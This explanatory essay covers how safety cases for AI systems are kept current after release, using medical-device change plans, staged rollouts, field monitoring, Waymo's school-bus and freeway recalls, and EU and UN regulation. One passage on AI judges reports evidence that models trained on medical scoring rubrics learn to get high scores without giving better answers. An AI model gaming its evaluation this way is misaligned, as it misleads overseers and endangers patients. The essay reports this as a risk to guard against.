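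Few AI devices have these plans by any count. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, in a study reported in Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Other sources give higher shares. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024, and Innolitics found them for 30 of the 295 clearances of 2025. These two counts add up to 58, more than Dabek's total for three years, so the researchers must have counted differently. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found that 12 of 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026 mentioned a plan.

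Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity to improve devices and say the barriers haven't been identified. One plausible barrier is that a maker has to know its future changes in enough detail to write tests for them. Some makers may also not want to update a device that sells well. None of these counts covers what happened to patients after an update, so they don't show whether the plans are safe. The public can't check much either. Only 72% of the 43 plans had all four elements the study looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users.

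### Keeping the safety case current

A plan made in advance covers only the changes that the maker foresaw. Developers who release software every few weeks can't foresee most of their changes, so some researchers want them to update the safety case along with the system. This approach, called continuous assurance, starts with version control for evidence. Developers record the model, data, test software and hardware that produced each test result. If any of these changes, the result no longer counts until someone repeats the test or explains why the result still applies.

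Developers then run regression tests, which check that the new version still handles cases that earlier versions got right. The tests should also include past failures, such as a type of bleed that the detector once missed. These tests are easy to repeat and good at catching old faults that return. But developers keep adjusting the model to pass them, so the final evaluation still needs fresh data.

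A safety case can also contain a claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose both versions of the bleed detector examine the same 500 bleeds. The old version flags 445. The new one finds 15 that the old one missed but misses ten that the old one found, so it flags 450. The improvement is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from one point worse to three points better. If the company had tested each version on a different set of 500 bleeds, the interval would have been nearly twice as wide. Comparing versions therefore lets the company reuse old evidence with little new testing, but any doubt about the old version carries over to the new claim.

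Small losses can also add up. If each version may be one point worse than the last, ten updates could lower performance by ten points without any of them breaking the rule. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original, which is a simple way to prevent this.

The next safeguard is a staged rollout. Suppose 200 hospitals use the detector, and each sees 20 bleeds a month. An update doubles the share of missed bleeds from 10% to 20%. If all the hospitals install it at once, it will cause 400 additional misses in the first month. If only ten do, it will cause 20, and the company should notice about 40 misses instead of the usual 20. It would probably not notice an increase from 10% to 12%, because that adds only four misses, a difference that chance often produces. The company also needs to learn the correct diagnoses fairly quickly, or it will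 extend the rollout to more hospitals before it can tell whether the update misses more bleeds.

If a rollout goes wrong, the company can return to the previous version, but this won't undo any diagnoses already missed. It should decide beforehand what result would trigger a rollback, because people who have worked on an update for months are likely to find excuses for early failures. The old version also has to be safe to use. If the company released the update because the old version missed bleeds on the new scanner, going back restores that problem, and the hospital may have to stop using the software with that scanner.

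### What newer work adds

Researchers have begun to connect these steps. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* uses the example of a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. Engineers label each claim in the safety case with the monitor that checks it, the minimum confidence they will accept, and the estimated cost of new evidence. If confidence falls below the minimum, for example 95%, the software reopens the claim. After a change, the claims are sorted into valid, invalid and uncertain, and the engineers decide which evidence to renew first based on its cost and importance for safety.

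This would address some of the gaps Cârlan and colleagues found, including the lack of an estimate of how much a change matters. But only the design stage exists so far. A software plug-in rewrites part of the safety argument when the results of one verification tool change, but engineers still have to link the results of a second tool by hand. The method also relies on numerical confidence scores, which Bloomfield and Rushby would avoid in most cases.

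*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding roles for organisations outside the developer. One tool updates the developer's safety case after every round of testing, a government body or accredited third party uses another to check the result, and a public-sector registry keeps each approved version. An auditor could then see which claims the developer weakened between releases. The paper's case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, so it provides little evidence about how the proposal would work for a car or a medical device.

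### The dispute over one-time approval

A single approval is hard to rely on for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models. Researchers and some developers have started to write safety cases for these models. In 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from the older field of safety assurance, criticised this work for focusing on justifying the decision to deploy a model and neglecting the rest of the life cycle. In nuclear power, by contrast, operators maintain a safety case from the design of a plant until its decommissioning.

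Lee and colleagues explain why this matters especially for frontier models. Engineers design a braking system for a specific function, but people discover many of a frontier model's abilities only after training, and some only in use. A safety case that relies on a model being unable to do something dangerous may therefore become invalid when a user finds a better way to prompt the model, even if nobody has changed it.

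Companies that build products on these models also may not control the updates. Suppose a hospital tests an assistant for its emergency department in March, and the supplier replaces the underlying language model in June. Nobody at the hospital has changed anything, so no one starts a change impact analysis, and the safety case still describes the old model. A contract that fixes the version until the hospital has repeated its tests would help a lot, although suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. If the hospital modifies the model itself, it may take on new duties, because under the EU AI Act a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider.

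There is still a good argument for a formal decision at launch. A company that needs permission to launch has a strong reason to produce evidence, and it loses much of that reason once it has paying customers. A safety case that changes every day can also end up far from what a board or regulator approved, even if each change seemed too small to matter. The best response to the criticism of one-time approval is therefore to add more decisions, at fixed intervals and after major changes, as in the US defence framework.

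### Whether passing the tests is enough

A company could let its software release an update whenever every test passes. This is plausible, because the FDA is willing to consider plans for medical devices that update themselves, and suggests that makers set firm limits on what such updates can change. Automatic release would also avoid some human lapses, such as skipping a check or lowering a pass mark because a customer is waiting.

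How well this works depends on what goes wrong. If a conversion error damages the bleed detector's weights, an automatic comparison with the original will catch it more reliably than a human reviewer would. Automatic tests will also catch a loss of accuracy on old scanners, if they include scans from those machines. But if the hospitals begin to rely on the detector at night without a radiologist on duty, a missed bleed becomes much more dangerous and every test still passes. The tests would also pass if the radiologists who labelled the scans had overlooked the same faint bleeds as the model. In both cases, someone has to notice that the tests are not measuring the right thing.

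Developers increasingly use a second AI model to judge the first, which makes the problem harder. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses language models that score the answers of medical AI systems. If a company uses these scores to choose its next update, the judge's mistakes influence the product, and the same judge is unlikely to detect them afterwards. Using a judge from another company may not help much, because some evidence suggests that different model families make the same errors. There is also evidence that models trained on medical scoring rubrics learn to get high scores without giving better answers.

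Choosing the version with the highest score exaggerates the results even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose a company trains 20 equally good versions and releases the top scorer. If random errors in the scores have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the top scorer will on average look about 1.9 points better than it is. The company might report this as progress, although a version picked at random would have been just as good.

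*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any change that an AI judge selected, which the maker would document under its predetermined plan. In its guidance, the FDA already asks for test data that developers can't access, but it sets no standard for how good an AI judge has to be. An independent evaluation would remove the exaggeration in the example, because the chosen version would be scored again on new cases. It would be slower, and its benefits are untested, but it seems reasonable for a device that influences treatment.

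*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* suggests automating the work for low-impact claims and keeping people for high-stakes ones. This is sensible, and it would let safety engineers spend their time on the night shift problem instead of copying test results into documents. But a developer in a hurry has an obvious reason to classify a change as low-impact, so someone outside the development team should make or check that decision before the update begins.

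## Whether monitoring after release catches what was missed

Some dangers appear only once people use a system. For example, staff on a night shift may come to rely on a bleed detector. Developers therefore have to keep looking for faults after release. They log what the system does, compare the logs with their safety claims, and look for inputs unlike the ones they tested. Users, police officers and others report incidents. Someone then has to investigate, restrict the system's use if necessary, and repair or retire it.

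### Logs and safety performance indicators

A useful log records the software version, the inputs, the system's decision and what happened next. If a hospital's log leaves out the version, nobody can tell whether a run of bleeds missed by the system began with an update. A car's sensors produce more data than a company can keep, so engineers choose events that trigger a recording, such as hard braking. This limits what they can find, because a car that fails to detect a closed lane won't brake for it, and its log may look the same as one from an ordinary drive.

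Engineers use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to connect logs to the safety case. The idea comes from UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. An SPI is a measured quantity tied to a safety claim, with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, that shows the claim may be false. For the claim that a car stays stopped for a school bus, the SPI might be the share of encounters in which the car moves off while the bus's stop arm is still out, with a threshold of one in 1,000.

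Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, distinguish lagging SPIs, such as the number of accidents, from leading ones, such as how often a model classifies objects with low confidence. Accident counts measure harm directly, but only after it has happened, and serious accidents are usually too rare for the counts to show a change quickly. Leading SPIs give earlier warning, but the developer has to show that they predict harm.

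A safety performance indicator (SPI) is of little use if nobody reopens the safety case when the indicator breaches its threshold. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) report that people in the car industry widely treat the safety argument as something to write after the design work is done. Loba and colleagues want every developer to plan from the start how to monitor the argument and update it after release.

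### How field data can lower confidence in a claim

Herd and Heinemann let SPI results change the confidence in a claim automatically. Their example is a detector for traffic cones at motorway construction sites. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief (*b*), disbelief (*d*) and uncertainty (*u*), which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against it,

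*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

Before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of less than 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty, because good results on a dataset of unknown quality don't justify so much confidence.

In operation, a monitor checks ten camera frames at a time. A frame violates the SPI if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method first adds the new observations to the old ones. If there were violations, it also moves some of the belief to disbelief as a penalty. In the invented example below, the share it moves equals the disbelief in the SPI for those ten frames, which is 3/12 after three violations:

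| Opinion about the claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| After ten frames without a violation | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| After ten more frames with three violations, before the penalty | 87.5% | 7.5% | 5% |
| After the penalty | 65.6% | 29.4% | 5% |

An ordinary Bayesian update would stop at the third row. Herd and Heinemann add the penalty so that a violation lowers confidence immediately and a clean record restores it only gradually. With the penalty included, the 65.6% is better treated as an alarm level, at which someone has to investigate or restrict the system, since it is not the probability that the claim is true.

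In Herd and Heinemann's simulations, belief in the cone detector fell when it missed partly hidden cones and then slowly recovered. On a real road, belief might recover much too fast. In their example, it returns to 93.3% after 17 windows without a violation, which a camera taking 30 frames a second records in under six seconds. The method assumes that the windows are independent, but successive views of the same cones are not, and Herd and Heinemann plan to relax this assumption. Their monitor also counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so belief would rise while the car drove along a road without cones. A developer could fix both problems by counting each construction site once and leaving out roads without cones.

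The bigger obstacle is that the monitor needs the cones' true positions. The experiment had these because the simulator placed the cones. A real car that misses a cone can't record the miss unless another sensor, a map or a person shows that the cone was there.

### Unfamiliar inputs and distribution shift

Many monitors check only the inputs because correct answers are scarce. A car can check each image for signs that it is unlike the training data and slow down immediately if it finds them. Engineers look for gradual shifts by comparing groups of inputs, which they can do on separate computers without delaying the system's decisions. Nirujan and colleagues describe designs that compress each input to a few numbers and compare the distribution of those numbers with the original distribution.

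One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 40% of a hospital's old scans are darker than a certain level and 65% of this week's are, the gap at that level is 25 percentage points. The statistic is the largest such gap at any level. With 200 scans in each group, chance alone produces a statistic above about 14 points once in 20 comparisons. If the hospital tracks 40 features every week and uses that threshold, it should expect two false alarms a week, and its staff may begin to ignore the alarms.

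A real shift may also be harmless, as when new scans are darker but this doesn't cause the detector to miss anything. Conversely, if doctors begin to treat much smaller bleeds, the detector's old standard becomes inadequate even though the scans look the same. Nirujan and colleagues report two partial remedies. Engineers can create artificial shifts during development to find which statistic best tracks a loss of performance. They can also map the causes of each input, which helps them tell a faulty data feed from a change in the world.

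### When the right answer comes late or never

The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry, which Nirujan and colleagues include among their 44 studies, monitors how imaging AI performs in clinical use. A registry is valuable partly because one hospital sees so few cases. If a hospital treats 20 bleeds a month and its detector normally misses 10% of them, it will miss four or more in about 13% of months by chance, so four misses are weak evidence that the detector has got worse. Fifty such hospitals would normally have about 100 misses a month between them, so 200 would be clear evidence that it had.

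The readiest yardstick for an imaging model is the radiologist's report, but radiologists make mistakes too, and they may already have seen the model's output. In this invented example, the detector flags 900 of 1,000 bleeds in both columns. The only difference is how carefully radiologists read the scans it didn't flag:

| In 1,000 scans with a bleed | Careful radiologists | Radiologists who rely on the detector |
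|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector and reported | 880 | 880 |
| Missed by the detector but reported | 70 | 40 |
| Detector's sensitivity, judged by the reports | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| Detector's true sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Bleeds that nobody reports | 50 | 80 |

The detector looks better in the second column because radiologists overlook more of its mistakes. A hospital that watched only this figure would see an improvement while more patients went untreated. The hospital could guard against this by having other radiologists reread a random sample of unflagged scans without seeing the detector's output. This is expensive, but it would measure misses that the reports leave out. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, 1,000 rereadings would find about 11 bleeds that the detector missed.

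Some errors become clear only when the patient comes back weeks later. If a company waits three months for these later diagnoses but updates its model every two months, it will always be measuring a version it has already replaced.

### From an incident report to retirement

People outside a developer can report events that its own monitors missed. US regulators also require developers to report crashes. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the same day and filed the required report five days later. It reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. A near miss is not a crash, so regulators may learn of it only if someone else complains.

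Investigators then have to find the cause, which may lie in the model, a map, a human operator or the surroundings. This can take weeks, so the company may need to restrict the system before it understands the fault. On April 20, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside detected what might have been impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed its maps and weather rules that day to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. It decided to issue a recall four days later, while engineers were still working on a permanent fix. Such a restriction is fast because it changes the operational design domain rather than the model, but it works only if the company can identify where the danger is.

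The next step is repair, which for software often comes before the recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, from May 2025, covers collisions with gates and chains by vehicles running software that the company had begun to replace in November 2024. A recall therefore does not always require a car to return to a workshop. After the repair, the developer has to check that the fault is gone and run regression tests to check that nothing else has broken.

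If no repair is good enough, or the supplier stops supporting the system, the last control is to retire it. A fleet operator can take an old generation of cars off the road fairly easily, but a hospital first has to arrange another way to spot urgent scans. That is a good reason to plan for retirement before anyone depends on the system.

Nirujan and colleagues find that existing tools tend to detect, document or govern isolated parts of this work, and rarely connect a warning during operation to a person who has to act on it. Waymo has both monitors and committees, and its recent recalls show what can happen at each step.

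### School buses

On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to this release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

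Waymo dates the first known event, which it found through its own field monitoring, to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. On the same day in Atlanta, a car stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. The two accounts may describe the same incident. A media report about the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17. NHTSA wrote in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had likely happened before, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

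Waymo's engineers had noticed a rising rate of such events and found the cause in October. On October 30, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. After what Waymo calls "successful validation", it updated the cars between November 5 and 17. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on December 2, and the company filed the report on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations, the last from November 14, and no collisions.

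The incidents continued, and the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by early December. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, a student was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of the district's incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that at least three came after November 17. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so. Waymo told Axios it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

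An incident on January 12, 2026, had a different immediate cause. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

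On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. The agency stated that most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo reported the fix complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, although it can lead to a demand for another recall.

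NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so "a majority" is hard to interpret. Waymo's recall report lists at least 13 incidents before the fix was complete, counting the 12 citations and the event of September 22. If NHTSA counted all of them, a majority means that at least 14 came later. Fourteen incidents spread over the following year would be a large improvement on 13 in nine weeks. If they all came before March, as Waymo's reply might suggest, the weekly rate fell by only about a third. The absence of citations since March is encouraging but weak evidence, because someone has to see and report a violation before there can be a citation, and the event of September 22 didn't lead to one.

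### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars also entered closed freeway lanes. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it handled such closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Some had failed to recognise the construction zone or had prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

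The Safety Board decided on a recall on June 8. Waymo first filed the recall without a finished remedy. The amended version, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car if it might be in one. Waymo began installing the software on June 16, started to return to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

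*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the autumn incidents. Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9. The next day, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the repeated incursions. Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide.

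Within days, the company issued two recalls, as *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported on November 21. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before it filed the recall. The other, concerning closed freeway lanes, still had no final remedy at the end of November, and the cars were staying off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

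### Why the vehicle counts differ

The documents give six different figures for the number of vehicles, mainly because the fleet grew and each document covers a different part of it:

| Document | Vehicles | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus investigation, October 2025 | 2,000 | NHTSA's estimate for the fifth-generation driving system |
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation driverless cars with the faulty software |
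| Flood recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth- and sixth-generation driverless cars |
| Construction-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars that could use freeways without a driver |
| School-bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Vehicles in NHTSA's review of the 2025 fix |
| Closed-lane and hand-signal recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 each | Apparently the whole fleet, in both generations |

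The query covers 172 fewer vehicles than the recall it examines. Some of the recalled cars may have left the fleet, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo has publicly explained the difference. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) says the query covers nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. That fits the June figure, but the share is under two-thirds by the later count of 4,488. The five recalls from December 2025 to November 2026 add up to 19,705 vehicles, more than four times the size of the fleet, but this total does not show how many separate cars were recalled because most cars appear several times.

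### What failed in each case

| Case | The system's behaviour | The check on the fix | The response |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | An update made cars drive on when they should have stayed stopped; in January, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. | Waymo validated the fix, but incidents continued. NHTSA hasn't decided whether the fix was inadequate. | Eight weeks from the first known event to the completed fix; the recall report mentions no restriction near schools. |
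| Freeways, spring | Cars passed closure signs, and later drove between cones. | Measures taken after the Phoenix incidents did not prevent the different failure in May. | Waymo restricted freeway driving twice. |
| Freeways, autumn | Cars entered closed lanes again. | The June software did not prevent this, but the cause may be new. | Eight incidents in about five weeks, then three in a day, before California's ban. |
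| Floods | A car slowed for deep water but didn't stop. | There was no final fix to check when Waymo filed. | Waymo restricted driving the same day. |

The school-bus fix is the clearest case for a better check, because testing it doesn't take hundreds of millions of miles. If each of 3,000 cars met one stopped school bus in a school week and none committed a violation, the rule of 3/*n* would support a claim that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 goes wrong. The company would need an independent record of when the stop arm was out, since a car that misreads a bus will also log the encounter wrongly. A school district could supply that record, because many buses already carry cameras that film passing cars.

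The January incident shows why the check has to cover the whole service. Even if Waymo had proved that its software no longer prioritized keeping clear of a school bus over waiting for it, the remote assistant would still have sent the car past the stop arms. The failure was in the human fallback, so a test of the complete service would include assistants answering questions about buses under time pressure.

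### Did the monitoring work?

There is a good argument that Waymo's monitoring caught what its release review missed. It found the first known school-bus event, and the company's engineers traced the cause within weeks. Waymo restricted driving on the day of the flood incident and, in another case, the day after seven cars entered construction lanes. It reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane incidents. No release review can find everything, so a company that detects faults early and restricts its service is doing what the safety case requires.

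The opposing argument is that the public shouldn't have been the ones to discover how these cars behave around stop arms and traffic cones. Both are common on American roads, and Waymo's release criteria include the rules of the road. The fault's rarity is a partial defence. If it appeared in one school-bus encounter in 100, a release test with 20 encounters would have missed it 82% of the time. But 300 varied encounters would have had a 95% chance of revealing it, and a company that does most of its testing in simulation can run that many.

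The lack of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations in total. Even if none led to a collision, that would show only that fewer than about 12% of such violations do, and a risk close to 12% would be serious when children are crossing the road.

The record best supports the first argument on detection and the second on repair. Waymo found several of these faults quickly, but its cars kept passing school buses after one fix and entered closed lanes again about three months after another. In the autumn, it kept its cars on freeways through eight incidents, although six had been enough for a restriction in April. If Waymo published how many stopped school buses its cars meet each month and how many they pass illegally, outsiders could judge the next fix without waiting for a federal query.

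## Who should approve a release and who can withdraw it

California was able to bar Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026 because the company drives there under a state permit. No federal agency had approved the driving software before its release. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, but an aviation authority has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it.

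These arrangements differ in who bears the burden of proof. A company with a permit has to keep satisfying the agency that issued it, so the agency can act before the cause of a problem is clear. To force a recall, NHTSA has to show that a defect exists. California stopped the freeway trips within days of the latest incursions, while NHTSA was still examining the school-bus fix more than a year after it opened its first investigation.

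### Seven sectors compared

The table uses two terms from product law. Under type approval, an authority approves a design, and the maker can then build any number of copies. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that an EU government has authorised to assess products.

| Sector | Who approves a release | What the approver examines | When the system changes | Who can stop its use |
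|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles, US | The manufacturer; some states also require a permit | Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags; permits cover the service | The company decides, unless its permit has to change | NHTSA, through a recall; states, by suspending a permit |
| Road vehicles, UN rules | A national approval authority | Both: safety management, the safety case and test results | The authority decides whether the approval still holds | The authority, by withdrawing approval |
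| Civil aviation | An aviation authority, such as the FAA or EASA | Both: the development process and the aircraft's behaviour | The authority approves major changes | The authority, by ordering repairs or grounding the type |
| Medical devices | The FDA in the US; a notified body for riskier devices in the EU | Both: evidence about the device and the maker's quality system | Significant changes need a new review, unless a predetermined change control plan covers them | The FDA or EU national authorities, through a recall |
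| Nuclear power, UK | The site's licensee, with the regulator's permission for important steps | Both: good practice in production and an independent assessment | The licensee grades the change; the regulator must agree to the most serious ones | The licensee, or the regulator by directing a shutdown |
| Industrial machinery, EU (from January 20, 2027) | A notified body for safety components that use machine learning; the maker for most other machinery | A sample, a single unit or the maker's quality system | A substantial modification needs a new assessment | National authorities, by ordering a withdrawal or recall |
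| Defence, US | Officials inside the department | Both, under the framework that Kapusta and colleagues propose | A new assessment after major changes and at intervals, under the same proposal | The department itself |

In British nuclear power, approval is specific to a site, and the licensee that runs the site has to justify each computer-based system for that plant and that use. The FDA, by contrast, clears a device for every hospital that might buy it, and usually nobody from outside checks whether a particular hospital's scanners and night shifts resemble those in the tests. The nuclear arrangement suits AI better because the hazards depend heavily on the surroundings, but it costs more, since 200 hospitals would need 200 safety cases. The nuclear regulator has also looked for difficulties before licensees apply. In 2023, it co-funded research on AI in a regulatory sandbox (a trial outside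 the formal approval process), for which Adelard wrote example safety, security and environment cases.

In defence, the approver is also the customer. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most such systems before formal development and again before fielding. Those officials can demand access that an outside assessor might never get, but they also work for an organisation that wants the system soon. Kapusta and colleagues write that the Pentagon must field AI faster than it has in the past if it is to remain competitive.

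The sectors mostly agree on being cautious about systems that keep learning in service. The new UN rules exclude driving systems that modify themselves in real time. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a continuously learning system at a nuclear site, because the licensee would have to show that every possible change in the system's behaviour is safe. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a slightly more open position at the FAA. The agency's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which developers train before deployment, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation and needs extra monitoring. The paper also finds that aviation guidance for the years after certification remains vague or leaves the work to developers and operators. An authority with strong powers before release may therefore have little agreed guidance on what to check afterwards.

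### The UN rules for automated driving

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The first of the two instruments, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that use UN type approval, such as Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU's members. The second, Global Technical Regulation 26, also covers countries with other systems, including the United States, Canada and China. It takes effect only through each country's own rules, as the law firm Sidley explained in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) while the text was still a draft. Canada, for example, still has to put it into domestic law (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). The adoption therefore doesn't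 change how a company releases driverless cars in San Diego.

UN Regulation 185 on driverless vehicles will probably take effect around the start of 2027, because the 1958 agreement behind it gives governments six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which seems too early for Regulation 185. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

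A manufacturer must run a safety management system throughout the life of the driving system, and auditors must check that management system. The manufacturer must also present a safety case and show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. It must support these claims with simulations, track tests and real-road trials, and show that the simulations are credible. After release, it must monitor and report how the vehicles perform, and each vehicle must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data.

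This combines the process and system perspectives but sets few numerical limits. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass marks. This is reasonable because feasible tests can show little about rare crashes, but it gives approval authorities a lot of discretion. One authority might accept the invented fleet that halves injuries but endangers more cyclists, while another might refuse it. Countries that apply a UN regulation generally accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer would have a reason to apply to the more lenient authority. In-service reports could later reveal that an approval was a mistake, provided that authorities share them and the authority that gave the approval is willing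 to reconsider.

### The EU's later deadlines

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI, such as risk management, data governance, documentation and monitoring after sale. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers explained that standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on October 21, 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

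Systems already on the market get an exemption that could discourage improvements. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case. For example, a maker that first sold a bleed detector in July 2028 could still sell the same version in 2032, but it might have to comply with the whole Act if it redesigned the model to find more bleeds. Medical device law would still apply to the old version, so patients would have some protection.

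Makers of medical devices also have to follow two sets of rules, product law and the AI Act. Experts at a conference in Barcelona asked for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products (RAPS, *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*). The amended Act partly meets this request. It requires the European Commission to specify by August 2, 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that the Commission can limit the matching duties in the AI Act.

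Lawmakers chose a different solution for machinery. They removed it from the group of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly, and put it with cars and aircraft, where the Act mostly works through each sector's own rules. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by August 2, 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself applies from January 20, 2027. (The first published text had January 14, a miscalculation that the EU corrected within a week, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* records.)

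In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object to this change. They imagine a forklift with AI that should brake when it detects a person. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, but the AI fails to recognise him and the forklift doesn't brake. It keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that the change leaves workers' safeguards unsettled until 2028, and that manufacturers' use of standards in the meantime can't replace protection in law.

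The regulatory gap is smaller than this suggests. After the postponement, the AI Act's duties for products would not have applied to the forklift before August 2028 anyway, and the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements will apply from January 2027. The greater danger is that the Commission will miss its deadline, which is plausible because delays to standards were among the reasons for the postponement. If the Commission misses it, medical devices would come under the AI Act's duties in August 2028, while the forklift's AI would have no equivalent rules.

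### A safety component without a clear route to approval

ifm electronic, a German maker of industrial sensors, has worked with two universities on how a company could get approval for an AI-based safety component. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, analyse the procedure and its obstacles, without reporting a completed certification. (Homologation means official approval.) Their example of such a component is a detector that finds people near a machine.

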